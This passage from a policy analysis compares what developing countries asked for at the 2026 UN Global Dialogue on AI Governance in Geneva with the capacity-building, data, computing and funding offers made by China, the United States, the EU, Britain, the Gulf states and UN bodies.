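In Geneva, developing countries asked for stronger institutions, computing power, usable data and money so that they could depend less on decisions made in Washington or Beijing. China, the United States, the European Union and the Gulf states each offered part of this but said little about money. None of the governments that spoke after Li Lecheng in the plenary answered him directly.

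### What the Group of 77 and China asked for

The Group of 77 (2026) made four requests in the full text of its statement, which Uruguay shortened for the plenary, and put capacity-building first. It wanted capacity-building to become a "permanent pillar" of international cooperation and go beyond "isolated training activities". It also asked for support for universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations, along with technology transfer and fair access to data.

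A three-week course in Wuhan for 25 officials from different countries is close to what the Group meant by isolated training. Fudan's work in the Global Network of Centers and Xi's planned application centres are still at an early stage, but they fit the request better because they involve institutions that could keep helping after a course ends.

The Group's second request was for money. It wanted governments to put into practice the "innovative voluntary financing options" in a report by the Secretary-General. Because the options were voluntary, governments could easily agree to this without having to pay. Even so, neither Li nor Jia Guide offered a contribution in their 6 July speeches, and Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports none from Jia.

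The Group also wanted the Dialogue to go beyond speeches and help governments find partners and get advice from experts across the UN. China's 5,000 training places would have suited that purpose, but Xi announced them in Shanghai rather than at the Dialogue.

Finally, the Group asked for better coordination within the UN, with the Scientific Panel supplying evidence, governments setting the direction and UN agencies using both to provide practical help. WAICO could make this coordination harder because it is another organisation outside the UN.

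China aligns itself with this bloc, so Uruguay was also speaking for China when it asked for help that China is unusually able to provide. China could argue that the old industrial countries should pay first, as developing countries have long argued about climate aid. That argument is weaker for AI, because only the United States has more AI computing power than China.

The full text is somewhat closer to China's position than Uruguay's speech was. It calls for "full respect for national sovereignty" and puts governments at the centre of the process. But it does not mention unilateral economic measures, and it describes human oversight and safeguards against discrimination as essential. The Group complained that poor countries need practical help to apply such principles.

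### Could anyone check the promise?

The South Centre, a research and policy organisation of developing countries, made more demanding requests. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) lists seven actions. One was to treat the data used to train AI as a sovereign resource, so that a developing country controls how others mine its national data and gets a fair share of the benefits. Another was to make technology transfer mandatory and combine it with training.

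Mandatory transfer would be uncomfortable for every country with a strong AI industry, including China, which has drafted export controls of its own. China does better on open-source AI, which the South Centre wants more of because countries can adapt open models to their own languages and avoid getting locked into one supplier's products.

The South Centre also asked for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes", which is a good test of any offer. Xi's promise of 5,000 training places is measurable, but without a published budget or running total, nobody outside China can check whether it is funded or how many places have been provided. China could make the promise auditable at little cost by publishing a table of the courses online each year.

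Algeria's minister made a similar point in the plenary, saying that principles "without mechanism and measurable progress" are not enough (United Nations transcript). Costa Rica's minister wanted the world to judge AI governance by the capacity it builds and the inequalities it reduces, not by the number of principles published. Most of the speeches in Geneva, including several by countries asking for help, would do poorly by that standard.

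### Data, regulators and electricity

Some governments asked for things that training alone cannot provide. Lesotho's deputy prime minister said many African countries have plenty of data, but not in a form that AI can use. Lesotho proposed a framework for turning scattered public records into secure, organised data. A health ministry, for example, might have years of clinic records in paper files and incompatible databases. A course can teach an official why this is a problem, but the ministry still has to pay people to sort the records.

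Costa Rica asked for "decision-making capacity", which its minister described as the ability to adapt models to local languages and institutions, govern data, assess risks and influence international standards. The Chinese course programmes are weak on risk assessment. The minister said Latin America and the Caribbean have more than 660 million people but have attracted just 1 per cent of global AI investment.

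Cambodia's minister spoke immediately after Li, and his first request was for technical training for regulators, particularly in developing countries. He also asked governments to share information about new AI products and about incidents. His requests suggest what future courses should contain, though they were hardly a rebuke, since Cambodia is friendly to Beijing. In the session on AI divides, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme (UNDP) explained the urgency, saying that AI is already entering countries through government purchases and private vendors faster than institutions can keep up (United Nations transcript).

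In the second day's plenary, Malawi's minister asked for investment in energy, computing power and skills, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, another machine-made transcript. He complained that Malawi lacks the scale of richer countries but has to meet the same standards. Indonesia's minister summed up a similar complaint as "capacity before compliance". The slogan is a fair plea for help, but a government could also use it to delay protecting its citizens.

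Pakistan's minister said "inclusion without investment is an empty promise" and asked for shared computing power, open models and support for data infrastructure. Pakistan and Indonesia took part in the WAICO signing the following week, so even governments willing to join a Chinese organisation want much more than training courses.

### Did anyone answer China?

In the national speeches that followed Li's, no one replied directly to his proposals. Senegal's minister mentioned China, but only in a list of countries with centres in the Global Network. The lack of replies does not mean that everyone agreed, since ministers had a few minutes each and mostly read prepared statements, and the chairs cut several of them off.

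Before Li spoke, Saudi Arabia's minister made the sharpest remark about China's position in the industry. He said that two countries held 90 per cent of the world's computing power and AI intellectual property, and asked whether the UN's other members would accept this. He named neither country, but the Scientific Panel's figures on computing power leave little doubt that he meant the United States and China. On the second day the Maldives asked the countries leading in AI to build it "as a bridge, not as a wall", a request that also applied to both.

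### What the United States said

Tanner and colleagues describe US participation as working-level. The US speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, while China, Germany and many smaller countries sent ministers.

She argued that AI's benefits depend on widespread adoption, which governments can encourage by using AI well themselves and building public trust. She also said that companies know far more than governments about where the technology is going, so voluntary cooperation between the two is the only approach to AI security that can keep up. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, a summary by the G20 Interfaith Forum, agrees with the transcript on the importance of adoption, trust and industry.

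Strickland also said the Trump administration wanted to share American AI with the world. She hoped to spread the "full AI stack", from chips and data centres to models and applications, across partner countries, and saw this as an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy". She did not mention China, though she came closest when she hoped for "prosperous collaboration and peaceful competition". She had not mentioned a global fund or the UN's role in governing AI when the chair cut her off midway through an invitation to work with the United States.

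This was milder than earlier American statements. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States did not block the August 2025 resolution that created the Dialogue, but it spoke against the idea at the Security Council a month later, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the office where Strickland works, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026).

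Strickland didn't withdraw that position, and her remarks fit it. The United States is willing to discuss AI at the UN but wants to offer help country by country and through American companies. China is more willing to use UN language and UN groups, though it also makes many of its offers directly.

Kratsios urged countries to build "sovereign" AI on American technology. Chinese officials use "digital sovereignty" to defend a country's right to choose Chinese technology. Both governments therefore promise independence to countries they want as customers. The Lebanese minister's definition of sovereignty, "capability and choice", is more useful to a buyer than either government's use of the term.

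### What the EU and its members said

Roberto Viola, a director-general at the European Commission, spoke for the EU and its member states. In the written version of his speech, the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he called for rules based on scientific evidence and international human rights law, and warned against a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technology regardless of the consequences. He named no country, so the warning could apply to China, the United States or a company in either.

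Viola offered developing countries the EU's experience in regulating AI but named no new money for them. The investments he described, in supercomputers and large AI computing centres, were for Europe. The EU's own account of the week, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), has the same emphasis.

The EU had sounded more generous at a preparatory thematic session, where its *EU Statement* proposed that the Dialogue explore ways to help developing countries build "sovereign capacity across the full AI stack". Viola's text does not include that idea, and the only sovereign AI system it mentions is Europe's own. A country that came to Geneva looking for computing power would have noticed the omission, though he may have left the idea out only for lack of space.

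Some European governments offered more practical help. Britain said its AI for Development programme supports 13 AI laboratories and is helping to build tools in more than 40 African languages. It also described a maternal health service in Kenya that has reached millions of mothers. The Netherlands offered its public register of about 1,500 government algorithms as a model for others to adapt. Such a register would help a ministry learn which AI systems its own government is running, and it costs far less than a data centre.

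### Help from the UN itself

A country looking for help can start with the UN AI Resource Hub, an online directory that UNDP built with the ITU and UNESCO. On the second day of the Dialogue, UN officials presented an improved version with a new page for training, fellowships and other capacity-building help. This meets part of the Group of 77's third request by making UN expertise easier to find.

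Officials said the Hub lists more than 1,000 AI initiatives. A UNESCO official, presenting this year's figures on capacity-building, counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies. Only 87 initiatives, about one in seven, involve more than one body. The official also counted 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but only 152 items under training and the reporting of results. These add up to more than 623, perhaps because some initiatives produce more than one item.

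The UN's help therefore leans towards tools and research, although the Hub's figures for 2026 include more training and fellowships than the year before. China's numerical pledges are mainly for training. The two could complement each other if, for instance, a Chinese course taught officials to use a UN tool for assessing risks. But the Hub is a directory with no money to hand out, and the counts don't measure quality.

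Some UN training is on a larger scale than China's. UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, said in the session on AI divides that the organisation had provided training and tools for more than 50,000 civil servants and judicial staff in recent years. That is ten times the number of people Xi promised to train, but El-Enany did not say how many had taken a course and how many had only received tools such as a downloadable guide, which involves much less than three weeks of training in Wuhan. UNESCO also connects 53 schools of public administration and partner institutions in 116 countries, which is closer to the lasting institutions that the Group of 77 asked for.

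Kenya hopes to train 20,000 public officers by 2027 using a new course by UNESCO and Oxford University. That is four times as many people as Xi promised to train across the whole developing world, in much less time. The Kenyan course can hardly include a long stay abroad, so each place is presumably much cheaper. Because it trains many people in the same government, officials are also more likely to have colleagues who understand what they learned.

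### Who would pay for a global fund?

Senegal's minister listed four proposals from the Secretary-General's report: a global fund for AI, a platform for coordinating donors, a way to make in-kind contributions, and the Global Network, which is the only one of the four that exists so far.

Before the Geneva meeting, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to support skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. That is about 0.6 per cent of the nearly half a trillion dollars that private investors put into AI infrastructure in 2025. Divided equally among the members of the Group of 77, it would give each about $23 million. A small country could train many officials and organise a lot of public data with that amount, but it could not build a large data centre.

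In the plenary, Pakistan and Zimbabwe joined Bangladesh, Nepal and Botswana in supporting a fund, and Namibia suggested one for developing countries. All six would expect to receive money from the fund, which would rely on voluntary contributions. China, the United States, the EU, Germany, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not mention it in the parts of their plenary speeches they had time to deliver.

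On the opening day, a Swiss journalist asked how large the fund would be and whether it might be running by the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027 (United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026)). That would be a sensible deadline for donors too, because delegates could then see who had paid.

Contributions in kind may suit China better than cash. It could register training places, computing time or help with adapting Qwen as contributions, and American companies could do the same with their own services. Recipients would have less choice than with money, because they would get whatever the donor had to spare. But if the UN published what each donor had promised and delivered, outsiders could audit China's offer in the way the South Centre wants.

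### How China's offer compares with the others

The offers are hard to compare directly because they differ in kind. The table uses figures that governments and organisations have made public, and "none given" in the money column means the speaker in Geneva named no sum.

| Who | Kind of help | Size | Money | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Courses, open models, application centres | 5,000 training places in five years | No published budget | Limits on trainees' age, rank and health |
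| UN AI Resource Hub | Directory of UN help | 623 capacity-building initiatives | No grants | Relatively little training |
| Proposed global fund | Skills, data, computing power | Not yet set up | $3 billion sought | Relies on voluntary payments |
| United States | AI exports, supply-chain partnership | 24 signatories to Pax Silica | Three agreements of $1 million to $50 million, for tracking shipments | American technology, partner countries |
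| EU | Experience with regulation | No figure | None given | Little direct help with infrastructure |
| Britain | AI laboratories, language tools | 13 laboratories, over 40 African languages | None given | Works in Africa and Asia |
| United Arab Emirates | AI infrastructure in Africa and South America | No figure | None given | No terms given |
| Saudi Arabia | Partnership, AI ethics centres | No figure | None given | No terms given |
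| India | Exchange through the Global Network | No figure | None given | No separate programme announced in Geneva |

China is the only government in the table with a target for the number of people it will train. That deserves some credit, since missing a target can embarrass a government. China is no more open than the others about money. Britain's offer is smaller in scope but closer to what Lesotho and Costa Rica described, because its laboratories and language tools are meant to give participating countries something lasting.

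The American offer has two main parts. At the Delhi summit in February, Washington announced new initiatives under its American AI Export Program, according to New Kerala's *US Rejects Global AI Control, Pushes Sovereign Tech Stack at Delhi Summit* (2026). The other part is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting AI-led growth.

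Pax Silica has little to do with capacity-building yet. According to Tanner and colleagues, its first funding is for a system that would speed up shipments of chips and minerals by checking where they come from, starting with Panama's ports. The three agreements would total at most $150 million. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise wondered what the initiative had to offer, since it has no public roadmap. Many of its signatories mainly wanted reassurance that Washington would not cut off their access to American models, as it had just done with Fable 5.

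American companies may matter more than either programme. El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, told the session on AI divides that Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to provide its AI free as a personal tutor for every pupil in state schools. The government had also handed out more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets for use with Google's classroom software. But pupils in some mountain areas used their new laptops to play solitaire because they could not get online, and a free Chinese model would not have solved that problem.

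The Gulf states, which have money and cheap energy, offer help from outside the two AI superpowers. The United Arab Emirates' minister said his country was investing in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America. Qatar announced a global coalition on AI and invited others to contribute. Saudi Arabia called itself the "partner of choice" and spoke of reaching six gigawatts, presumably of data-centre capacity, but did not say how much of it poorer countries could use. Senegal, speaking for the Global Network, credited Saudi Arabia and Kenya with starting it, which supports the Saudi account of the Network's origins over Fudan's.

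India's minister said that the Global South must close its "glaring capacity gaps" before it can take a full part in governing AI, but he did not offer a programme to close them. India takes part in the Global Network, and already did when the network had only 14 member countries, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Like China, India speaks for developing countries and has a large technology industry, so it could become a serious rival to China in offering training if it chose to.

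### Taking help from several sides

Many governments are already accepting help from more than one power. Chile and Kazakhstan both joined Pax Silica at a summit in June. Chile's development agency also advertises Chinese courses. Kazakhstan belongs to the Global Network alongside China, and its president praised WAICO during a visit to Shanghai in July. Thailand's minister told the Geneva plenary that his country was "not the line between competing powers" and invited everyone to test AI rules in Thailand.

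This is a sensible way to get better terms, and the Pax Silica declaration is nonbinding, so a country can sign it and still send officials to Wuhan. Doing both will become harder if Washington or Beijing starts to demand loyalty in return. Malaysia's DeepSeek project has already run into American pressure of that kind. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some participants feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together make AI governance look like a contest between two camps. A country that has trained its own regulators and organised its own data would be better able to refuse a demand for loyalty, whoever paid for the training.
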